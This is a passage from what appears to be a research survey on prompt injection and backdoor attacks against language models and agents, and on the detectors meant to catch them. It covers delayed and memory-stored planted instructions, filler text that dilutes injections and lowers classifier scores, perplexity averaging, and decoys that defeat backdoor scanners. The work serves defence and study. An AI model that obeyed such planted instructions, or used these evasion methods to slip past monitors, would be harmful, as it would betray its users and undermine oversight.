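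On average, planted instructions succeeded 8.8% of the time when they were meant to take effect during the same request, and 27.0% of the time when they were meant to take effect during a later request in the same session. With the delay, the success rate rose for six of the seven models. It rose from 17.9% to 74.1% for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 6.2% to 9.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 3.7% to zero.

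GPT-5.4 was less resistant when the agent could save the instruction to a searchable memory, and the attack then succeeded 35.2% of the time. A model can therefore ignore a delayed instruction in the conversation but follow it after saving it as a note. Saved instructions can also succeed after an attack has failed. Among the cases where Qwen3.5-Plus had saved the instruction, the attack initially succeeded 41.0% of the time, and the total rose to 85.6% after another trigger in a new session.

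Li and colleagues tested planted facts, such as a false product number that the agent later uses, in sessions of up to 20 requests. The success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% as the session grew, but stayed above 60% when the agent had stored the false information as a reusable skill. Planted instructions, which they did not test in these sessions, may become less effective at a different rate.

### How DeFuse finds the condition

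A filter that checks only new messages finds nothing when the user says thanks, because that message is harmless. Szczepaniak and colleagues built DeFuse, a detector that scans each document for the wording of a conditional instruction before the agent reads it.

DeFuse's training set has 7,844 examples. Half are real emails from the energy company Enron. A program generated the other half by filling 32 sentence patterns with 10 condition words, 24 triggers and 104 payloads, which gives 798,720 possible combinations, not counting optional introductory phrases. These instructions stood alone in training, without a document around them, which prevented DeFuse from learning to associate attacks with the subject of the surrounding text.

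DeFuse examines 15 words at a time, moving forward five words each time, so a 100-word email gives 18 overlapping windows. A small program called FastText turns each window into 384 numbers, and a simple classifier uses them to score how closely the window resembles the planted instructions in the training data. The document's score is its highest window score, so the filler around the instruction can't lower it.

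DeFuse is fast enough to run on everything an agent retrieves. It took about 1.2 milliseconds per document in the main comparison, and less than 10 milliseconds on average for 2,000 words, on a laptop without a graphics processor.

### Its effect on attacks

In a separate AgentDojo test with Llama 3.3 70B, explosive prompts succeeded 34.3% of the time without a defence. DeFuse lowered this to 3.0%, using a threshold that also flags 5% of harmless tool outputs. If these errors were independent, an agent that reads 20 harmless documents would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

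A stricter threshold worked much worse. The team aimed for a 1% false alarm rate, but 4.5% of the harmless outputs scored at least 0.9999, so close together that no threshold could separate the top 1%. The nearest usable setting flagged only 0.1% of harmless outputs and left 25.8% of the attacks working. At the 1% target, two existing detectors retrained on explosive prompts did better, leaving 7.5% and 8.1% of the attacks working.

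These success rates come from applying each detector to recordings of the undefended agent. An attack counted as blocked if the detector flagged any tool output in the recording, even one without the instruction, so some false alarms may have counted as successful defence. The calculation also doesn't measure how often blocking documents would stop the agent from finishing the user's work.

### Documents from 20 to 2,000 words

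Szczepaniak and colleagues tested whether a long document can hide an instruction, using Hillary Clinton's published emails cut into pieces of seven lengths. At each length, they used 500 harmless pieces and 500 with an instruction in the middle. AUC, used earlier for TrojanLM, is 1 if every piece with an instruction scores higher than every harmless one.

| Words | AUC | Harmless documents flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | Attacks caught with no false alarms |
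|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0000 | 6.4% | 99.8% |
| 50 | 1.0000 | 17.0% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 30.6% | 99.2% |
| 250 | 0.9997 | 58.4% | 98.2% |
| 500 | 0.9996 | 85.6% | 96.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.9986 | 98.4% | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 0.9978 | 100% | 96.8% |

Long filler barely affected how DeFuse ranked documents. Even at 2,000 words, documents with an instruction nearly always scored higher than harmless ones. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, DeFuse flagged every harmless document of that length, because each extra window of text is another chance for a false alarm.

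The last column shows what a higher threshold could achieve at each length. Its figures are somewhat optimistic, because they use the threshold that suited those 500 harmless documents, and a new set might include one with a higher score. The position of the instruction made no clear difference. In 100-word texts, AUC was at least 0.9998 whether the instruction came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end.

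Other collections gave the same result. The team set a threshold that should flag 5% of harmless Enron emails and applied it to full-length documents from these collections. DeFuse flagged 46.0% of Wikipedia articles, whose median length was 979 words, and 83.9% of government reports, whose median length was 6,690 words. When the team cut all the texts to 100 words and set the threshold for that length, DeFuse flagged at most 8.5% of any collection. Document length was therefore the main problem, and a defender would need a higher threshold for longer documents.

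### Unfamiliar wording and adaptive attackers

DeFuse did less well on instructions built from parts it had not seen. The team trained it on 70% of the patterns, introductory phrases, condition words, triggers and payloads, and built the test attacks from the remaining 30%. With more natural phrasing, it caught 88.0% of the attacks while flagging 4.7% of harmless texts. The test attacks still had the same general structure and kinds of goal as the training ones, so instructions written from scratch could be harder to catch.

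The harmless texts were mainly emails, web pages, encyclopedia articles, government reports and chat data. None of the collections consisted of software documentation, which often has legitimate reasons to tell readers to run a command if something happens. DeFuse's false alarm rate is therefore uncertain for the README files used against the coding agents.

Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test DeFuse against an attacker who rewords the condition to evade detection, and they name this as the main direction for improving the detector. AdvBDGen and SteganoBackdoor had already shown that attackers can optimise natural-sounding text to evade detection. An attacker with a copy of DeFuse could try different wordings until one scored low enough, though the agent would still have to understand and follow that wording.

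The paper also reports tests only of triggers in the user's messages. An attacker could in principle make an instruction activate on a certain date, for a particular user or when confidential data arrives, but the paper gives no success rates for these triggers.

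## The same instruction in coherent and meaningless filler

DeFuse scores 15 words at a time, so the rest of a document can't lower the score of a planted instruction. Most detectors score a whole passage at once, and filler could affect them by making the passage longer and, if it reads like an ordinary document, by making the instruction look harmless. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) separated these effects by surrounding the same instructions with equal amounts of coherent and meaningless text.

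### What the two kinds of filler did

The test covered three small classifiers that developers can place in front of a chatbot or agent: ProtectAI-v2, from the security company Protect AI, and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each gives a text a score between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the text contains an attack. The instructions contained nothing harmful but would divert a model from its task, for example by making it answer in emoji or another language.

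Biswas added as many as 600 characters of filler to the same instruction, using either text from a normal document or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI-v2's average score was 0.007 with the document text and 0.600 with the padding. If length alone hid the instruction, both scores would have fallen. Prompt-Guard-2's score stayed near zero at every length with either kind of filler.

The two models fail for different reasons. ProtectAI-v2 can react to the instruction, but a coherent document suppresses the reaction. Prompt-Guard-2 hardly reacts to the instruction at all, so the filler has little to suppress. A defender might improve ProtectAI-v2's results by giving it smaller pieces of the document, but Prompt-Guard-2 would need training on instructions of this kind.

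A companion test compared instructions on their own with the same instructions inside documents. It also included openly harmful instructions, such as instructions to insert a scam. The table shows the average scores.

| Detector | Instruction | Alone | In a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | Harmless wording | 0.523 | 0.070 |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Harmful wording | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Harmless wording | 0.001 | 0.005 |
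| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Harmful wording | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | Harmless wording | 0.049 | 0.003 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | Harmful wording | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Biswas concludes that the detectors react to harmful content rather than to the presence of a planted instruction. The results for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 fit this conclusion, since it gave harmful instructions much higher scores than harmless-looking ones. The results for ProtectAI-v2 fit it poorly, because that detector scored the harmless wording more than twice as high as the harmful wording when the instructions stood alone.

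The high score of 0.600 in padding is also hard to interpret, because a detector may give meaningless text a high score whatever it contains. Scoring the padding without the instruction would show how much of the score comes from the instruction. The drop to 0.007 in a coherent document doesn't have this problem.

### Why a different threshold does not help

A low score counts as a miss only if it falls below the detector's threshold. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. For ProtectAI-v2, that threshold was only 0.028. Even with a threshold this low, ProtectAI-v2 missed 69% of the task-diverting instructions in documents, and it flagged 40% of documents that contained no instruction. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model also missed 69% of the instructions, and the smaller one missed 97%.

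ProtectAI-v2's AUC on these documents was 0.42, below the 0.5 expected by chance. A clean document was therefore more likely than not to score higher than one with an instruction, and no threshold could separate the two groups. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of clean documents, the three detectors missed 96% to 100% of the attacks.

A general chatbot did better at telling the documents apart. Biswas asked Qwen2.5-7B whether each text contained a prompt injection and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Its AUC was 0.91, although it missed about 80% of the attacks at the threshold set on ordinary prompts. A threshold suited to documents should therefore catch many more. However, a chatbot can follow instructions in the text it is checking. When Biswas added a sentence telling the model that the text was safe, it missed 31 attacks it had previously caught.

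### Whether the missed instructions worked

An instruction that the detector misses matters only if the model then follows it. Biswas asked two Qwen2.5 models to summarize the documents. The 3-billion-parameter model followed 43% of the planted instructions and the 7-billion-parameter model followed 41%, counting the scams and misinformation as well as the harmless-looking instructions.

The attacks that ProtectAI-v2 missed worked about as often as those it caught, so it was not just missing the weak ones. ProtectAI-v2 missed 64% to 68% of the attacks that worked, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 53% to 60%, and the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 missed 97% to 98%.

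The filler experiment was small. It covered three detectors, two of them from the same family, and 600 characters is only about 100 words. The target models were also small and had no other defence. Biswas calls the filler test exploratory because it was not part of the original plan, and recommends repeating it with other detectors and data.

### What detectors learn from their training text

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors, including the same three, but did not vary the filler. With thresholds that allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 caught 69% of AgentDojo's attacks, which appear in text from tools and openly give the agent orders. It caught only 10% of the attacks from BIPIA, the collection that Biswas used. ProtectAI-v2 caught less than 1% of the attacks from each collection.

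PIGuard caught 93% of the BIPIA instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task, but it had trained on other examples from BIPIA. The next best detector caught 39%.

PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks from another collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted all 62 in the output of an online shop's tools, PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks it had trained on and 56% of the others. Training on an instruction did not help PIGuard detect it in new surroundings. The detector that did best on both agent tests had trained on instructions inside documents and tool outputs. These results fit Biswas's finding that surrounding text can change how a detector scores a familiar kind of instruction.

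### Lengthening the document around a fixed attack

Real documents are often much longer than 600 characters. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested prompt injection in long inputs for four tasks: reviewing papers, screening CVs, reviewing code and summarising emails. In one experiment, the attack was an instruction to an AI reviewer to give a paper a score of 8 or 9 out of 9. The team varied only how much of the paper the model received.

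PromptLocate is a defence that finds the planted text and removes it. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The table shows attack success rates with each of these, with no defence, and with a simple method that repeats the user's request after the document.

| Text supplied | No defence | Repeated request | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
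| Abstract | 92% | 90% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 96% | 45% | 78% |

The added text made little difference to the undefended model, which already followed the attack's instruction almost every time, but it greatly weakened the two defences that had worked on the abstract.

The size of that effect is uncertain because the figures for the full paper match the benchmark's averages over all four tasks. For paper review alone, Liu and colleagues report 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign 8B elsewhere in the same work, so a like-for-like comparison would show a larger increase. They also caution that the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign might be more robust.

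They suggest that the extra text may dilute whatever signal the defence relies on, or may change the position of the attack relative to the user's request. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also used only coherent text, so it can't show whether the same amount of meaningless padding would have weakened the defences as much.

### Dilution and length

Tests of a related kind of detector give some evidence for dilution. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 detectors that look for harmful content, such as dangerous requests, rather than planted instructions. (Two models count twice because each has a strict and a loose setting.) They put a harmful passage among harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 words to 32,000. The average share of harmful passages caught fell from 76% to 25%.

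A second test filled the same lengths with repeated copies of the harmful passage, and the average fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss in the first test therefore seems to come from the shrinking share of harmful text. But repetition also gives a detector many chances to flag the passage, so the second test may understate the effect of length.

Long filler is evidently a much bigger problem for some designs than for others, a difference the averages don't show. WildGuard caught 86% of the harmful passages at the shortest length and almost none at the longest, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 84% to 69%.

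To see where the loss occurs, Chen and colleagues measured attention in six of the detectors. As the filler grew, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of three to five, and the detectors' preference for the answer "unsafe" weakened too. When they gave the detectors only the harmful passage, detection rose from 48% to 70%. When they kept the same amount of random filler instead, detection fell to 24%, so shortening the input helped only if the harmful passage remained.

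### Splitting a document into segments

If dilution is the problem, an obvious remedy is to split the document and check each piece separately, so that an instruction takes up a larger share of the text being checked. Chen and colleagues did this with the same six detectors, using settings that depended on text length, and improved the detectors' average results by 22% across five sets of tests.

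In LongPIBench, Liu and colleagues split each document into segments and flagged the document if the detector flagged any segment. Smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but more false alarms, and larger segments had the opposite effect. No detector did well on both measures at any segment size.

As with DeFuse, every extra piece of text is another chance for a false alarm. If its errors were independent, a detector could wrongly flag only about one clean segment in 2,000 to keep the chance of any false alarm in a 100-segment paper at 5%.

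Most of the nine detectors in LongPIBench were already making one kind of error on whole documents, either missing attacks or flagging clean documents. Protect AI's classifier missed every attack in all four tasks and raised no false alarms, while DataSentinel caught every attack on the paper-review task but also flagged every clean paper. PIShield came closest to a usable balance, with no false alarms, but it missed 13% of attacks in code reviews and 85% in emails.

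### Does long text bury the instruction?

Filler that hides an instruction from a detector might also hide it from the target model, which would make the attack useless. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) tested this with 694 questions, each paired with a short passage containing the answer and a planted instruction. They then had a language model expand each passage to about 4,000 words on the same topic. The table shows how often three models followed the planted instruction, averaged over five kinds of attack.

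| Model | No defence, short | No defence, long | Repeated request, short | Repeated request, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.2% | 87.4% | 61.6% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% | 75.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76.5% | 73.5% | 32.6% | 27.7% |

Without a defence, the longer text changed the attack success rate by at most five percentage points, and not always in the same direction. It weakened two defences that only warn the model about instructions in the data, raising attack success from 43% to 81% against one and from 51% to 80% against the other. Repeating the user's request as a defence worked slightly better in long documents than in short ones, perhaps because the request came after the document, close to the answer.

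*Where You Inject Matters* (2026) also found no clear effect of length in a smaller comparison. For attacks on GPT-5.4 through 15 files in coding projects, the correlation between file length and success rate was −0.34, which could be chance with so few files.

Phan and colleagues also show that coherent filler can help a defender. Their defence, MINE, keeps the sentences that are most relevant to the user's question and most similar to one another, so it is likely to discard an instruction about something else. On Llama 3.1 70B, MINE cut the average attack success rate to about 0.5% in both short and long documents. When the attacker knew the method and matched the instruction to the document's topic, the rate was 4.8% in short documents and 23.2% in long ones. The rate may have been higher in long documents because MINE kept 40 pieces of each, compared with 5 of each short one, which gave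 the attacker more room.

### Relevant text can make a model less cautious

Text around a request can also affect whether a model refuses it. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on harmful requests from the user, with and without a document of background material on the same subject. The documents averaged 5,424 words. All 16 models gave safe answers less often with the document. GPT-4o's rate of safe answers fell from 73.7% to 40.4%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 74.2% to 13.4%.

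The scoring partly explains these drops. With a document, the model had to answer safely twice, once with the request before the document and once with it after, but without a document it had to answer safely only once. A model that answered safely 75% of the time would pass both tests about 56% of the time if its errors were independent. That fall is too small to explain Llama's score of 13.4%.

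Lu and colleagues then compared three kinds of text of the same length for 400 of the requests: random words, a document about a different safety problem, and the original relevant document. All four models were least safe with the relevant document. Random words and the unrelated document had similar effects, so coherence alone made little difference. Relevance to the request mattered more, especially for GPT-4o and its smaller version.

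The effect of length differed between models. Lu and colleagues built shorter documents from the most relevant paragraphs and gradually added more. The two Llama models became less safe as the text grew, while the two GPT-4o models became much less safe with the first 500 words and then changed little. Relevance probably explains that initial drop in safety better than length does, since those 500 words were the most relevant.

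### Position and density

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested whether three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could find harmful sentences in a long text. They gave the models numbered lists of sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. When they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones the same, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences and made more mistakes in identifying them.

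They also varied the share of harmful text from 5% to 50%. The models found more harmful sentences as the share rose, but above about 25% they also mislabelled more harmless ones, so the best overall balance was at about that share. The models estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly accurately even when they picked the wrong ones.

The sentences in these lists were unrelated, so the lists resemble meaningless filler more than a real document. Pointing out a planted instruction also differs from resisting an attack, since a model may follow the instruction whether or not it recognises it.

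Position affected these two abilities differently. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that the models generally noticed harmful sentences best at the beginning of a list and worst at the end, although Mistral sometimes did slightly better in the middle. In LongPIBench, instructions were least likely to work at the beginning. Their success rate in code review was 53% at the beginning, 85% in the middle and 87% at the end, but for CVs it was 100% in every position. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't establish that a model is worst at noticing an instruction where it is most likely to follow it.

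## How length, fluency and detectability trade against each other

Adding text to an attack can strengthen it, hide it or expose it, depending on what the text is for and how the defender checks it. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What the text does | Who wrote it | Typical length | What length gained | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanLM | Contains one or two trigger words | Retrained GPT-2 | One sentence | Untested | STRIP and Neural Cleanse, some of the time |
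| Hidden Backdoors | Is the trigger | LSTM or PPLM | One sentence | More success on toxic comments, up to a 40-token cap | CLIBE |
| BadStyle | Is the trigger, through its style | Llama 3.1 | The whole request | Untested | BAIT, unless the attacker adds a decoy |
| Poisoned pretraining documents | Varies the surroundings of a fixed link | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A document | Untested | Untested, but the payload's web address recurs |
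| AdvBDGen | Is a different trigger in each prompt | A model trained against two discriminators | A phrase or the whole prompt | Untested | Nothing reliably; latent adversarial training weakened it |
| SteganoBackdoor | Teaches a trigger it doesn't contain | A word-by-word search | One sentence | Untested | Data filters, for a minority of sentences |
| Long trigger | Is the trigger | Shakespeare, or random words | About 30 words | Survival of safety retraining | Untested, but a reader would notice it |
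| MetaBackdoor | Meets a length condition | Existing articles | 90 tokens in one test | Length is the trigger | STRIP, at some lengths |
| FLRT | Surrounds a harmful request | A search program | A long opening and a short ending | A better combined score for strength and fluency | Repeated tokens and mixed languages |
| Explosive prompts | Surrounds a planted instruction | Authors of real emails | 20 to 2,000 words | Almost nothing against DeFuse's ranking | DeFuse, 15 words at a time |
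| Coherent filler | Surrounds a planted instruction | Authors of ordinary documents | Up to 600 characters | A far lower score from ProtectAI-v2 | A general chatbot, more often than small classifiers |

Five of the eleven cases did not test length, so we can't tell from them whether longer text would help. Even where length clearly helped, the benefit of fluency varied. Cao and colleagues compared a long coherent trigger with a long string of unrelated words on a second set of harmful requests, after heavy safety retraining. The coherent trigger did much better on Llama-2-13b (80% against 44%) but only slightly better on Llama-2-7b (60% against 54%). On the main set of requests, the unrelated words had done better on Llama-2-7b.

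In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,300 experiments with 12 attacks and concluded that longer triggers work better when the model has to write text. Their figures support this only in part. On harmful requests to Llama-2-7b, an attack with a longer trigger succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 44% for a simple attack with a short trigger. On two other models, the gap was four percentage points or less. The attacks also differed in ways other than trigger length.

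### How averaging hides a payload

Perplexity is the exponential of an average, so predictable text around a surprising payload lowers the score. The surprise of one token is its negative log-probability, measured in nats. A token at 7 nats has a probability of about one in 1,100. If a text has m payload tokens averaging a nats and n filler tokens averaging b nats, then

PPL = exp[ (m × a + n × b) / (m + n) ]

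Suppose, for illustration, the payload has 20 tokens at 7 nats each and the filler has 180 tokens at 3 nats each. The payload alone has a perplexity of exp(7), or about 1,097, and the filler alone has a perplexity of about 20. The whole text averages (140 + 540) / 200 = 3.4 nats per token, which gives a perplexity of about 30.

The first 20 filler tokens account for most of the drop in average perplexity, from 1,097 to 148. With 60 filler tokens it falls to 55, and another 120 lower it only to 30. An attacker who wants to pass a filter on average perplexity therefore needs some filler but gains little from a very long passage.

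A defender can undo the averaging by scoring short stretches of text and keeping the highest score. A 20-token window that exactly covers the payload still scores 1,097, however long the document is. If the window moves one token at a time, it will cover the payload exactly at some point. If it moves 20 tokens at a time, the payload may be split evenly between two windows, each with ten tokens of filler, and the highest score will then be 148. A window much longer than the payload brings the averaging back, since a 20-token window with only five surprising tokens scores 55.

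The effect disappears if the payload is itself fluent. If each payload token has a loss of 3 nats, every window has a perplexity of 20, with or without filler. *Logit-Gap Steering* comes close to this case. A perplexity filter lowered its success rate only from 76.9% to 76.0%, but lowered GCG's from 64.7% to 1.0%. An instruction planted in plain English is just as hard for a perplexity filter to detect.

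### Windowed perplexity in practice

In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) tested a filter with a ten-token window that moves one token at a time. They set the threshold so that the filter flagged only three of 600 harmless prompts (0.5%), then applied it to jailbreak prompts for up to 13 open models. The table shows the range across models and gives the length of the added text as a multiple of the original request's length.

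| Attack | Added text | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (gibberish string) | 1.1–1.4 times | 0–89.9% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (long template) | 36–76 times | 0–94.3% | 0% |
| SAA (long template and string) | 18–28 times | 0–94.3% | 0–3.1% |
| PAIR (rewritten by a chatbot) | 5–6 times | 6.9–66.0% | 3.1–20.7% |
| TAP (rewritten by a chatbot) | about 6 times | 5.0–78.6% | 1.9–20.1% |
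| LatentBreak (a few words replaced) | 0.06–1.1 times | 5.7–87.4% | 5.0–83.7% |

AutoDAN's templates are fluent on average, but Mura and colleagues found that they contain short stretches of surprising text. LatentBreak adds little text, and the filter lowered its success rate by at most about eight percentage points on any model. Its high success rates are partly due to weak models, though. One of them, Qwen-7B, answered 43% of the unaltered harmful requests.

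The filter may also catch long templates simply because they are long. A longer prompt has more windows, and any one of them could cross the threshold, even in harmless text. The harmless prompts came from three general collections, and the paper doesn't say whether they were matched to the templates for length. Testing harmless prompts as long as the templates would show how many the filter flags for length alone.

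### The cost of checking many windows

If each window of a harmless text raises a false alarm with probability q, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n windows is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A 2,000-word text has 398 windows of 15 words if a new one starts every five words. If the detector wrongly flags one window in 1,000 (q = 0.001), the chance of at least one false alarm in the text is about 33%. For a 100-word text, which has 18 windows, it is under 2%. To keep the chance at 5% for the longer text, the detector could wrongly flag only about one window in 7,800, and a threshold that strict would miss more attacks.

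Neighbouring windows in this example share ten of their 15 words, so one odd phrase can set off several at once. Because the windows are not independent, there are fewer separate chances of a false alarm than the formula includes. Counting only the 133 windows that share no words would lower the result from 33% to about 12%.

The results for DeFuse show the size of this error. At a threshold of 0.5, DeFuse flagged 6.4% of harmless 20-word texts, which have two windows each. If errors in different windows were independent, the false-positive rate would be about 3.3% per window, which gives the predictions in the third column.

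| Words | Windows | Predicted false alarms | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 45% | 30.6% |
| 250 | 48 | 80% | 58.4% |
| 500 | 98 | 96% | 85.6% |

The formula overestimates the false alarm rate at every length, but the actual rate still climbs steeply as documents get longer. Long filler therefore helps an attacker even against a detector that scores each document by its highest-scoring window. Longer harmless documents get higher scores, which makes them harder to distinguish from the attack, even though the filler doesn't lower the attack's own score.

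### Looking for a lasting change

A detector can also add up evidence from one token to the next, so that it needs no fixed window. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, used this approach to find adversarial text at the end of a user's request. At each position, their detector measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, called its entropy:

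H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. If the model splits its probability equally among four tokens, H is 1.39, and if it splits it equally among 100, H is 4.61. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its predictions, unlike perplexity, which depends on how probable the actual next token was.

The detector takes the application's system prompt as its baseline. It calculates the median entropy there and the typical distance from that median, then expresses each entropy in the user's text as a number of typical distances above or below the median. Calling that number Z, the detector keeps a running total W:

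Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 8. A single token with Z = 5 brings the total to 5, and five tokens at −1 bring it back to zero. Ten tokens in a row at 0.8 reach the threshold, although none of them is remarkable alone. (These numbers are invented.)

For each of six models, Alshaalan and Rodrigues used 1,012 attacks from five families, including GCG and BEAST, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexity of the three most fluent families. On Llama-2-7B, this matching made perplexity over the whole prompt useless for detecting attacks, with an AUC of 0.46.

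They also report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. Flagging every prompt in this evenly split test would give an F1 of 0.67. On Llama-2-7B, the entropy detector had an F1 of 0.82 and an AUC of 0.88, while the best windowed perplexity filter had an F1 of 0.74 and an AUC of 0.77. Across the six models, F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 for the entropy detector and from 0.74 to 0.83 for the best windowed filters. On Vicuna-7B, the two methods tied on F1, but the windowed filter had the higher AUC.

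On Llama-2-7B, every attack that set off the detector did so inside the added text. These attacks made up 79.6% of the prompts that set it off, and the rest were harmless prompts. For windowed filters, alarms purely inside the added text made up 17% to 46% of the total. Part of that gap comes from the measure, which doesn't count a window as inside if it straddles the boundary.

These figures also imply that the detector caught about 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts. If only one prompt in 100 were an attack, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Ordinary traffic may produce fewer false alarms than these deliberately difficult prompts, which included questions in many languages. Even so, the detector looks more useful for flagging prompts for a closer check than for blocking them.

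Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested it as a first filter on a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks. They sent only the prompts it flagged as suspicious to LLaMA Guard, a slower safety classifier. This avoided 42% of the calls to one version of LLaMA Guard and 34% of the calls to another, with F1 scores about the same as when the classifier checked every prompt.

Adding up small deviations contributed more to the improvement than using entropy as the signal. F1 on Llama-2-7B still rose to 0.87 when the running total used each token's negative log-probability, the quantity behind perplexity, in place of entropy.

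The detector's lead also disappeared on unfamiliar attacks. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one family of attacks and tested on that family, the detector's average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49, slightly below the best windowed filters. These scores are not comparable with 0.82, because the test had far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. The windowed filters had an advantage, since the comparison used whichever window size did best on each test.

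All of the attacks added optimised text after a request. The experiment did not test an ordinary sentence planted in an email, which might cause no lasting change in entropy.

### Why windowed perplexity did well in one test and poorly in another

Mura and colleagues found that windowed perplexity stopped nearly all long attacks, while Alshaalan and Rodrigues found it only moderately useful. The choice of harmless text probably explains much of the difference. Mura and colleagues used general instructions, whereas Alshaalan and Rodrigues looked for harmless prompts with perplexity as high as that of the attacks. A filter can separate gibberish from tidy English instructions far more easily than from a short question in another language.

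The windows also differed. Mura and colleagues moved theirs one token at a time, while Alshaalan and Rodrigues used windows that did not overlap, which can split a surprising phrase between two windows. The name AutoDAN adds to the confusion because two attacks share it, one that rewrites long templates and one that writes its text token by token. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested both, but used only the optimised ending of the template version.

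### Four properties called stealth

Researchers call an attack stealthy for at least four reasons: its text has low perplexity, its text makes sense to a reader, the backdoor rarely activates by accident, or the backdoored model passes checks on the model itself. An attack can have one of these properties without the others.

| Trigger | Low perplexity | Coherent | Few accidental activations | Resists checks on the model |
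|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fixed sentence | If it suits the text | If it suits the text | No | No |
| TrojanLM | Unclear | Mostly | Yes, after training on partial triggers | Partly |
| Hidden Backdoors | Yes, with PPLM | Mixed | Unclear | No |
| BadStyle | Yes, for several styles | Unclear | Depends on style and model | Only with a decoy |
| AdvBDGen | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Partly |
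| SteganoBackdoor | Yes | Doubtful | Not a goal, as the trigger is an ordinary name | Unclear |
| Long trigger | Unclear | No | Depends on the payload | Survived retraining |
| MetaBackdoor | Yes | Yes | No, for a minimum length | Yes, against BAIT |

The last two columns don't apply to FLRT or explosive prompts, which leave the model unchanged. FLRT produced text that had low perplexity but was not reliably coherent. An explosive prompt is a readable sentence, but a detector that looks for conditional instructions can recognize it by its meaning.

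**Low perplexity.** A fixed trigger sentence had about the same perplexity as clean text in the AdvBDGen experiments, but a much higher one in the BadStyle experiments. For AdvBDGen, Pathmanathan and colleagues put "Now answer the question" before a request, where it fits. For BadStyle, Wei and colleagues added a remark about a 3D film to unrelated requests, such as a question about databases. The two teams used different models to compute perplexity, but how well the sentence fit the request probably explains more of the difference. A trigger sentence that is fluent in one attack may therefore not be fluent in another.

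**Coherence.** Few of these experiments asked people to read the text, and those that did were small. A user may see only the model's answer, so the output can matter too. Zhang and colleagues paid raters to score text that GPT-2 wrote, half of it in response to prompts with a TrojanLM trigger. Non-toxic responses averaged 3.22 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.47 for human writing. But raters agreed that 93% of the responses classed as toxic were toxic, so the natural trigger did not hide the toxic output.

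Training can matter more than the trigger's wording in preventing accidental activations. In TrojanLM's text-completion attack, training on clean examples that contained only one trigger word cut the share of toxic responses to prompts with a single trigger word from 55–66% to 4–9%. Such examples also helped in the attack on toxic comment detection.

The payload also affects how often partial or incorrect triggers activate a backdoor. Single phrases from Cao and colleagues' long trigger rarely overcame a model's safety training. In ELBA-Bench, a version of the same attack changed how models labeled texts. Incorrect triggers activated it 51% to 84% of the time when the task was to name an emotion, but 5% to 11% of the time on a set of tweets. Most of the other attacks also had rates near 10% on the tweets, about what the models' ordinary mistakes would produce. Liu and colleagues found no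 type of trigger that was both the most effective and the stealthiest across tasks.

Without a decoy, BadStyle's six styles gave no extra protection against BAIT, which scans models for backdoor payloads. BAIT detected 92% of the models with these styles and 91% of those with the three comparison triggers. Adding a decoy cut detection to 27% for the styles and 43% for the other triggers. The decoy works because BAIT can flag any memorised text as a payload. In a clean Llama 3.1 model, for example, it flagged a standard line of web-page code.

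BadStyle's informal style usually worked as a trigger on support tickets, while Pathmanathan and colleagues found informal rewriting unreliable. These results conflict because BadStyle had a much easier task. It only had to make the model add one fixed sentence to an answer, with 20% of the training data poisoned. Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned at most 5% and wanted a different harmful answer to each request.
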